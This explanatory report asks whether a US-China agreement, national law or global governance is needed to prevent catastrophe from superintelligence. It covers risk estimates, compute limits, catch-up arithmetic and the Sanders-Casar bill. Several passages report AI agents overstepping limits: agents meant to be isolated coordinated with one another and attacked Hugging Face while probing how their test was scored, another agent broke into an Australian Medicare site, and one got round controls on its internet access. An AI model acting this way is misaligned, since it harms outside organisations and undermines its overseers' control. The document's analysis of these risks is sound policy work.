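# Is a US-China agreement on superintelligence needed to avoid catastrophe, or would national policy or global governance do?

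## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several large AI companies, most of them in the United States or China, are openly trying to. Some of the people leading that work think it could end in a civilisation-scale catastrophe, up to human extinction. People disagree about who would have to act to prevent this.

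One view is that national rules would be enough. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligence in the United States, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Other people would rely on a US lead or on deterrence. A lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability, and deterrence is the threat of sabotage or retaliation against a state that gets too close to superintelligence. Donald Trump said the US leads China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and he intends to keep that lead.

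A bilateral agreement here means a commitment between the United States and China, whether binding or not. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams in November 2026, wants to halt the training of new frontier models (models at or near the highest capability yet reached) and "negotiate a deal with China to make it international". Global governance means rules or institutions open to all states, such as a treaty body or a United Nations process. The Trump administration opposes it. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued before the UN Security Council in September that governments should not create new international structures that could constrain innovation.

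These camps overlap. The Sanders-Casar bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence anywhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, starts with the United States and China but is meant to bring in nearly every other state.

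### Superintelligence and "super intelligence"

The definition at the head of this section comes from Scher and colleagues. They keep superintelligence apart from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs at human level across all cognitive domains and would probably come first. Not everyone draws the line in the same place, and Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes that no technical threshold commands universal agreement. The Sanders-Casar bill sets a much lower bar. Its ban covers any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks, and also any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. An AI that merely equalled people would be illegal under that wording without being superintelligent in the stricter sense. (The draft treaty would stop such a system too if it could automate AI research, since it might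 then produce superintelligence quickly.)

A White House executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), creates a worse confusion. It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" and "AI" (Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the full text). Trump's explanation is that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The new term takes over the existing statutory definition of AI, which is roughly any machine-based system that serves objectives people have given it by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. That definition would cover a service that recommends films.

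So the US-China "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that the White House announced after the September summit is a dialogue about AI. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), gives its purpose as exchanging views on "risks and benefits related to SI". The two delegations could do that without ever discussing ASI. The press sometimes confuses the two meanings. One VOA article uses "superintelligence" both for the machine that a Meta executive fears and for the industry that Trump refuses to let "globalist regulation" stifle.

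The official meaning may still change. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order gave Kratsios 60 days, until late November, to send the president a proposed new legal definition. The order does not specify whether the proposal will be made public, and only Congress could write it into statute.

### Four kinds of catastrophe

Loss of control means AI systems acting against human wishes in ways people cannot stop or reverse. Scher and colleagues argue that this is likely on the present course. A modern model's behaviour comes from hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical weights set by an automated training process, not from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can tell from those weights why the model made a particular choice, or adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. Today's models already lie to users and exploit loopholes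 in their tasks despite their developers' efforts. A far more capable system with the wrong goals might disempower humanity on purpose, for instance to prevent people from building a rival to it, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. People in a country that never trained a large model would be as exposed as everyone else.

In misuse, the AI does what its user wants, and the user is a group or individual who wants to carry out a large cyberattack or make a new biological weapon. Pathogens and malicious code can cross borders, and so can open-weight models. These models' trained parameters are published, so anyone can run or modify them and nobody can recall them. A country with strict rules for its own companies would still face attackers who downloaded a model released in another country.

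War between powers by definition involves at least two states. AI could undermine the deterrence that now restrains them. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive weapon next year has a reason to strike this year, and may do so even if its expectation is wrong.

Extreme concentration of power can happen entirely within one country. A government, a company or a small faction could use AI for mass surveillance, propaganda and repression until nobody could remove it. National law is the obvious defence, but a poor one when the government is the offender. Some critics regard this as the only real danger on the list. In a post quoted by Common Dreams, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote, "The risk isn't the software. It's the technofascists." She sees no risk that superintelligence is coming.

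Scher and colleagues rank loss of control to a superintelligence as a far greater danger than misuse, war or tyranny. They think loss of control could be permanent, while humanity could probably survive the other three. A reader who rejects that ranking will want different things from an agreement.

### Necessary, sufficient, attainable

People who say "we need a deal with China" are often making three separate claims at once. An agreement is necessary if the risk of catastrophe cannot be kept acceptably low without one. It is sufficient if, once in force, it would keep the risk that low. It is attainable if the governments concerned could be persuaded to sign it and abide by it. Scher and colleagues think avoiding extinction requires "global coordination encompassing all relevant companies and governments". They believe their proposed agreement would be "technically sufficient" to hold off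 superintelligence if states adopted it today, but warn that advances in AI could weaken it later. They concede that the political will to adopt it does not exist.

Confusing whether an agreement is necessary, attainable or sufficient produces bad arguments on both sides. If China would never sign, an agreement would be unattainable, but it could still be necessary, in which case the right conclusion would be alarm. On the other side, proving that a unilateral pause (one country stopping frontier development whatever others do) would fail does not prove that a pause by two countries would succeed.

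The word "agreement" is also vague. A weak agreement might be something like the channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing announced in September. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had specified which incidents would justify using it. A strong one would halt frontier development, with verification (checking that the other party is keeping the agreement) and some way to deal with breakout. Breakout is when a party openly leaves or breaks the agreement and races to the forbidden capability before others can respond.

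Whether an agreement is necessary therefore depends on the risk and the kind of agreement. A hotline might stop a misunderstood cyberattack from turning into a war, but it would not stop a laboratory from training a system it could not control. A halt might stop the laboratory, but it would go much further than needed to keep humans in charge of missile launches. A strong agreement could even worsen the risk of concentrated power, since it gives governments new powers to monitor and forbid. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think the present course creates more.

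### Why the question became pressing in 2026

AI models have improved faster than the tests used to measure them. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put that length at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It estimated that the length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. By May it had estimated one model's length at 16 hours or more, but it considers its tasks unreliable above 16 hours. These figures don't measure superintelligence, because a system can work alone for a long time on the kind of task METR uses and still be mediocre at much else.

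An incident in July looked like a small loss of control. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps. Between 11 and 13 July, a large group of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring worked, which is far less serious than trying to seize power. But they attacked an outside company, and OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates its discovery that its own agents were the likely attackers to 20 July, a week after the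 attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. According to Outlook India's summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that loss of control would require future systems that could evade monitoring, pursue long-term plans and resist shutdown, and that current systems could not do these things well enough. The July agents had at least got round the measures meant to isolate them from one another.

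On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay titled "Superintelligence is Arriving". In the passages reprinted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he argued that AI is kept from surpassing humanity in every field by "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation", and no longer by a lack of intelligence. His main evidence was a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which an Anthropic mathematician had announced two days earlier after working with the company's model Claude. Wang reasoned that AI research is far less demanding than that proof, so models will soon automate it and improve themselves, a process called recursive self-improvement. He found it "hard to imagine" that humanity could control an unconstrained version of this process. He also called it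 lazy thinking to assume that superintelligence is inevitable.

The essay mattered because its author, Wang, runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, but its argument has gaps. Common Dreams described the proof as unverified, while The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* cited a report that independent mathematicians thought it almost certainly valid. Even a sound proof would show strength in a field where a computer can check the answer, unlike many other fields. Wang also did not say who should do what. Fithian complained that the essay neither promised that Meta would slow down nor called for governments to step in. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces a follow-up post from the next day, in which Wang praised Meta's safety work and its delay of a model, and repeated that "this path is not inevitable".

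### How likely do experts think it is?

Estimates of the risk range from Prescod-Weinstein's zero to the near certainty of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, has given 10 to 20%. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of 20% from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10 to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, as well as a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome.

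These numbers do not all describe the same event. Hinton's is about wiping out humanity. Bengio spoke of things turning out "catastrophic", and Amodei of something going badly wrong on the scale of civilisation, which people might survive. The survey offered extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome, and asked respondents to assume that AI already outperformed humans at every task. Its headline figure, that 38% said 10% or more, also means that 62% said less, so the median answer was below 10%.

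Such surveys have deeper problems. There are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate of catastrophe, and being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects on the world. People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about its dangers. Company leaders have reasons both to give warnings and to avoid them, since a warning can advertise a product's power or frighten customers.

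Still, the case for acting does not depend on a precise figure. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely than 10% and millions of times less deadly. Even a 1% risk would be far above what regulators accept elsewhere. But the figures don't show which of the four answers would lower the risk.

### Why everything comes back to chips

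A model learns by adjusting its weights over a huge quantity of data, and every adjustment costs arithmetic. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and the total used in training, the training compute, measures the size of a training run. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. In rough terms:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training

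An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A training run of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take one H100 about 300 years, or 10,000 of them about 12 days. Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100.

Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, so a state can hope to count the chips and monitor how their owners use them. A national licensing law or a treaty could rely on this monitoring. A policy of staying ahead of a rival also depends on controlling chips, using export controls to keep the best ones from that rival.

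Limits on training compute become less effective over time because of algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less computing. If better methods halve the operations a given capability requires, a legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP will allow models that would once have taken 2 × 10²⁴. A fixed limit therefore permits steadily more capable systems, which is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict some research as well as chips. Limits on training also don't prevent the use of open-weight models already in circulation, because users don't have to train them again.

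## Could the United States manage the risk with its own rules?

A US law could bind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI at once, without requiring other governments to agree or inspectors to visit data centres abroad. The uncertainty is what developers in other countries would do while American companies obeyed the law.

### Harm that crosses borders

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model without the safeguards its public products usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. Early on 19 June Australian time, it turned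 to the Medicare site, where it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company didn't tell Australia until 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach. It emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody there noticed the message for a day and a half. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised in person to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. At the hearing, he agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach by itself. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security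 incidents in which its agents had done things nobody intended, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

The damage was slight, and Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated". But Australia had no say in how OpenAI tested the model. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026), and ordered an investigation, but he could do little else. His government may introduce an AI safety law in 2027. Such a law could let Australia punish a foreign company after an incident, but Australian regulators would struggle to supervise a test on that company's own computers.

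The Medicare incident is good evidence that a country without frontier developers can't protect itself by regulating at home. The lesson for the United States is less clear. The developer was American, so a US rule on how companies isolate their agents during tests might have prevented the incident. The worry for the United States is that a foreign developer's agent could attack American systems while American developers follow strict rules. How soon that could happen with the most capable models depends on how far behind the foreign developers are.

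### How quickly would a rival catch up?

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that a pause by the United States alone "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They added that nobody knows how long it would take to get from the most advanced current AI to superintelligence, so six months could be most of the remaining time or a small part of it.

Newer estimates of the gap range from about four to nine months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in May 2026 and placed it roughly eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek had claimed that it roughly matched the newest of those models. CAISI also thinks the gap is widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that an independent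 index shows the gap holding fairly steady.

The UK's AI Security Institute found in July that the best Chinese open-weight models matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The comparison covers only cyber tasks. In late November the gap seemed to be widening. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put it at possibly up to nine months, citing US export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

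Other sources give the gap as a percentage, and it looks small. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index judged that it had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March (Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*). Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, which they called a record low, after an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year (ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3%, also "the lowest on record". These figures evidently measure different things, since 6% in June can't be a record low if the gap was 2.7% in March.

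A percentage doesn't translate directly into time either. Suppose American models score 80 on some test and Chinese models score 75, a gap of about 6%. If American scores have been rising by 30 points a year, the Chinese models are two months behind. If American scores have been rising by only 5 points a year, because the test leaves little room for improvement, the same gap is a year. Estimates in months are therefore more useful for working out how much time a pause would provide. But even those estimates mostly compare released models, and companies in both countries may have better ones they haven't released.

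The sum itself is short. Let L be the lead, in months. When the leader stops, the follower still has to cover ground that would have taken it L months at its old speed. If it now moves at a fraction s of that speed, then

catch-up time = L / s

If the leader is six months ahead and the follower keeps its speed (s = 1), the follower catches up in six months. If half of the follower's progress had come from copying the leader, and that half disappears (s = 0.5), the follower catches up in twelve months.

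| Estimate of the US lead | Catch-up if China keeps its speed | Catch-up if China's speed halves |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, cyber tasks (NDTV): 4 to 7 months | 4 to 7 months | 8 to 14 months |
| Scher and colleagues: about 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| CAISI (The Decoder): about 8 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| Ahmed: up to 9 months | up to 9 months | up to 18 months |
| Trump's claim: 12 to 18 months | 12 to 18 months | 24 to 36 months |

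The right-hand column probably overstates the benefit of a pause. American companies would presumably keep selling access to their existing models, and a Chinese developer could keep distilling them until it caught up. China would therefore be more likely to reach the level of those models roughly on schedule and slow down afterwards, when it had nothing left to copy.

That pattern still leaves the world with less advanced AI. If the United States had a six-month lead and paused for two years, China would catch up after six months, then spend eighteen months moving at half speed, making nine months' worth of progress at the old pace. Without the pause, the frontier would have advanced by twenty-four months' worth. The most capable AI in the world would therefore be Chinese, and about fifteen months less advanced than it would otherwise have been. If China didn't slow down at all after catching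 up, it would make eighteen months' worth of progress, and the pause would delay the frontier by only six months.

The fraction s could also exceed 1. Beijing might see an American pause as an opportunity and invest heavily, or idle American researchers might take jobs abroad. At s = 1.5, a six-month lead lasts four months.

### Using up the lead too early

Some people who want an agreement with China still oppose an American pause without one, because they think the United States will need its lead later. A developer with a six-month lead could spend five months fixing a dangerous model and still be first, but one that is level with its rival would fall behind if it stopped for even a week. The US government could forbid its own companies to build an AI that might overthrow it, but with a competitor just behind, officials would need to be far more certain of the danger before they acted.

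On this view, an early pause wastes slack on today's models, which are probably not capable of a takeover, and leaves none for the months when companies are about to build systems that are. People who hold this view compare an early pause with nuclear disarmament. They favour treaties that reduce arsenals, but would not want NATO to scrap all its weapons first and hope that Russia and China followed. They also warn campaigners that a US pause that never leads to a deal might leave the world worse off than no campaign at all.

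Critics of the slack argument describe three scenarios in which a US pause would help. China might get so far ahead that it had more slack than anyone has now, and could use it to be careful. It might feel less hurried once nobody was chasing it, and pause too. Or it might slow down because it had relied on copying American models and smuggling American chips. Defenders of the argument accept that all three are possible, but think it less likely that China would gain a commanding lead or choose to pause (Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has said that China will not pause). They grant that China would slow somewhat without a leader to copy, but they expect the gap to close anyway, and most of the slowing to come early, when it matters least.

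Some pause campaigners reject this reasoning. They argue that a country shouldn't develop dangerous capabilities, whatever other countries do. They also expect a US pause to make the world safer on balance, because competitors would have no American frontier research to copy and would take longer to produce the insights themselves. The two-year example above gives them some support on the speed of AI progress worldwide, but none on which country would lead.

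The slack argument has weak points too. It assumes that a few months near the end would make AI much safer. If alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, turns out to need decades of research, six months won't solve it and losing them matters little. The argument also assumes that somebody would use the slack. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States leads China "by a lot" and would "keep it that way". Preserving that lead won't improve safety if the government never intends to use it for caution.

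### Does anyone want the United States to pause alone?

The blogger Scott Alexander writes that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause", in which America would stop while China carried on. Opponents of a pause often talk as if its supporters did want that, and his Astral Codex Ten post *Every Debate On Pausing AI* parodies them with a dialogue in which one speaker keeps proposing a mutual pause and the other keeps denouncing a unilateral one. PauseAI, which he calls the biggest activist group in the field, asks mainly for a treaty that China would sign. Yudkowsky writes that the goal is not for one country to stop research and fall behind. David Krueger, who spoke at recent protests, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause, followed by the United States and China, and then everyone else. Alexander invites anyone who disagrees to name someone asking for something different.

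Several campaigners agree with him. ControlAI, a group that wants superintelligence prohibited, opposes a ban on new data centres in the United States alone. Its paper *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* calls such a ban "unilateral disarmament". It notes that Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, openly pursues superintelligence, and that no plan can prevent superintelligence if it leaves rivals free to build it. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up in San Francisco, told Common Dreams that he supports a "temporary, global pause".

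Other people come close to what Alexander says nobody wants. Fithian, the Berkeley statistician, would halt training "immediately", before making a deal with China. PauseAI itself has urged individual countries to pause right away. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced earlier in 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*), would stop construction of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed a safety law. The Sanders-Casar bill would halt advanced development at home before any foreign government had promised anything. Casar acknowledged that people in the tech industry object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Roll Call quotes him replying that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance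 for risk. His reply gives a reason to regulate AI companies but doesn't address China.

So Alexander is right that most of these people would choose a mutual pause if they could have one. They differ over what the United States should do in the meantime, and some would have it stop first and negotiate afterwards.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. It combines a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence.

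The bill's pause applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold every year, which is one way to account for algorithmic progress. At the rates given earlier, 10,000 H100 chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in about a month. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty with a limit ten times lower, at 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B exceed the treaty's limit but fall below the bill's.

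During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune the systems it covers, or deploy any they had not yet released. Products already on the market could stay. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar said, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The pause has no fixed end and would run until the new department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Both steps depend on Congress and the president. A president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. If staffing and rule-writing took a year, the pause would outlast a six-month lead.

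After the pause, development would resume under a licence. Scripps News lists the main conditions: a company building advanced AI would have to obtain a federal charter, give regulators full access to its systems, staff and facilities, and get federal approval before releasing a model. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

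In a summary published on 3 September, Sanders and Casar proposed a permanent ban on systems that "match or exceed" human abilities. The ban in the bill as introduced is narrower, covering AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity (Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints the sponsors' announcement). A system that only matched human abilities would therefore not be banned on that ground alone.

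It might still be illegal on another ground, because the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. Casar said the bill would also prohibit "AI building AI", meaning recursive self-improvement. This provision addresses loss of control most directly, because it would stop the process that Wang and others fear long before it produced a superintelligence. But the word "deceive" could make the ban too broad. Today's models sometimes lie to users, so a strict reading could cover systems that no one would call precursors to superintelligence.

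People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years or be banned from the industry for ten years. A company could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology to the government for destruction. Sanders said he modelled the penalties on the laws against developing nuclear weapons.

The bill, like any national law, has much less power over other countries. The new department would work with the State Department to get the international agreements the bill calls for, and US policy would also include coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. The domestic pause would not depend on any of this, and would start and end on American terms whatever China did. The think tank ITIF (2026) argued that such a ban would "hand China a strategic advantage without eliminating the underlying risks". The catch-up calculation supports the claim about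 China's advantage if the pause is long. But ITIF understates the effect on risk, because the ban would remove the risk from American laboratories, which are ahead according to most of the estimates above.

Some politicians and campaigners who share the sponsors' fears want the deal to come before the ban, or at least alongside it. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban. He had earlier urged Trump and Xi to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal.

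The bill is in committee. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed it, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) called it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. After November's midterm elections, Sanders called on "the new Democratic majority" to pass a pause and a ban. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January, and Trump could veto it if it passes.

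### Rules short of a pause

Most AI regulation lets development continue but requires companies to test their models, publish their safety policies and report problems. Whether it would make the United States lose its lead depends on how much it costs companies and how much it delays their work.

Alexander estimated the cost in his 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He put the annual budgets of two testing nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, at about $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for OpenAI to do similar work because a big company pays higher salaries. He expected OpenAI's next major model to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would be about 0.1% of the total at most. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1%.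 He added another 1% for rules that safety campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

He then compared this with the American advantage in computing power. By his count the United States had ten times as much as China, which he thought gave it a lead of one to two years. If safety rules made training 2% more expensive, an American company that could have trained a model ten times bigger than China's best could still train one about 9.8 times bigger.

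The loss is even smaller when measured in time. Assume, as his figures suggest, that the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute advantage. Then a cost increase of 2% against a tenfold advantage uses up

log(1.02) / log(10) ≈ 0.9% of the lead

That is three to six days out of one to two years.

Figures from 2026 allow a rough check of Alexander's estimates. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review past agent runs for misbehaviour, using about 7,000 specialised chips. That comes to over $180 million a year, which is seven times Alexander's allowance for testing but under 1% of the cheaper training run he had in mind. Kwon told the inquiry that a "low double-digit percentage" of OpenAI's computing power now goes to improving alignment (Information Age). If that means 15%, and all of it counts as safety work, the tenfold advantage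 shrinks to 8.5 and about 7% of the lead disappears. However, no law required OpenAI to do this, and alignment work also has commercial value because customers don't want agents that misbehave.

The most outdated input is the US lead, which Astral Codex Ten put at one to two years and independent testers in 2026 measured at four to nine months. Perhaps China has more computing power than Alexander supposed or uses it better, or perhaps a tenfold advantage produces a shorter lead than he thought. Export controls are the main tool for preserving the lead, and he warned that letting Nvidia sell its best chips to China could cut the advantage to about twofold, doing far more damage than any safety rule would. Even then his conclusion holds, because a 2% cost would use up about 3% of the lead.

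Delay threatens the argument more than the expense of testing does. If a law held up the development of each new generation of models by a month, it would use up a sixth of a six-month lead, many times more than the expense of testing would. A rule that made companies wait for approval before release would delay development less, provided they could keep training the next model while they waited. The Sanders-Casar bill would cause a serious delay because it would stop the training itself.

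Alexander also suspects that some safety rules would help the United States against China. Rules that force companies to secure their data centres keep Chinese spies out, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle. He adds that visible American caution might strengthen those in China who argue for caution, and that cheap rules now could prevent a panicked overreaction after an accident. These benefits are hard to measure, but the rules cost so little that even small benefits would outweigh the cost.

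### What the law requires now

Federal rules currently do very little to manage the risk. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily share models with the government before release (ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). His administration has ruled out mandatory licensing before release, under Executive Order 14409. Members of Congress have proposed several milder alternatives to the Sanders-Casar bill. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model posed a catastrophic risk. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would establish CAISI in law and provide for independent organisations to verify developers' safety work (summarised by the Office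 of Rep. Trahan).

The states have gone further. California's SB 53 is in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). According to Alexander's 2025 summary, written before New York settled its final text, both laws require the largest developers to publish a safety policy and the rules they set for their models' behaviour, and forbid them to retaliate against whistleblowers. Developers must also test whether a model can hack critical infrastructure or help make biological weapons, and tell the government if it can. SB 53 also makes them disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft.

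The European Union's AI Act has a similar aim. It requires developers that offer sufficiently powerful general-purpose models in Europe to secure them, assess and reduce their "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is powerful enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same figure as in the Sanders-Casar bill. In July the EU postponed a separate set of duties, for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, until December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

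These laws help most against misuse, because a company that must test whether its models help people make biological weapons will probably notice if they do, and may fix the problem. They help less against loss of control, because a company can publish its safety policy, run its tests, report alarming results and keep working towards superintelligence. And a developer with no staff, assets or customers in California, New York or Europe has little reason to comply with these laws, even if people there can download its models.

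Existing laws and company policies barely address the risks of concentrated power and war. The EU's AI Act exempts military, defence and national-security uses. State laws that make companies report to the government offer no protection if the government itself abuses the technology, and a company's safety policy won't reassure a rival state that fears a surprise attack.

### How far companies have stopped by themselves

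In 2026 some companies held back voluntarily, although no rival had promised to do the same. In January Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused too. In February Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office cited both remarks in support of the data centre moratorium, though neither man had offered to go first.

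That same month Anthropic weakened the strongest promise it had made. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what safeguards its models need, and had committed the company to pause development if it lacked them. The new version dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). This is the slack argument applied to a single company, which will stop only when its rivals are far behind. Anthropic would rarely have such a lead in a tight race, so the new pledge offers the least protection when competition is most intense.

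AI companies did pause some work after the summer's security incidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic, whose own models had broken into three organisations during tests, halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got round controls on its internet access. It said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training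 of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026).

A two-week pause uses up about 8% of a six-month lead, a much larger share than the 2% that Alexander thought regulation might add to training costs. The two companies' pauses show that some restraint is possible despite competition. But each company was fixing its own security after a particular failure and planned to resume work when it had finished. Neither was waiting for anyone to solve alignment, which could take years. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the UN Security Council in September that they were willing to slow down, and in the same session they urged governments to agree on global safety rules (Scripps News).

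## Could a US lead or the threat of sabotage take the place of an agreement?

Anthropic's revised promise to pause applies only when its rivals are far behind. Some people want the United States to build a similar lead over China, of years instead of months, as an alternative to an agreement. Another alternative is to threaten sabotage against any state that gets close to superintelligence, in order to deter states from trying. Neither approach would require China to sign anything, at least at the start.

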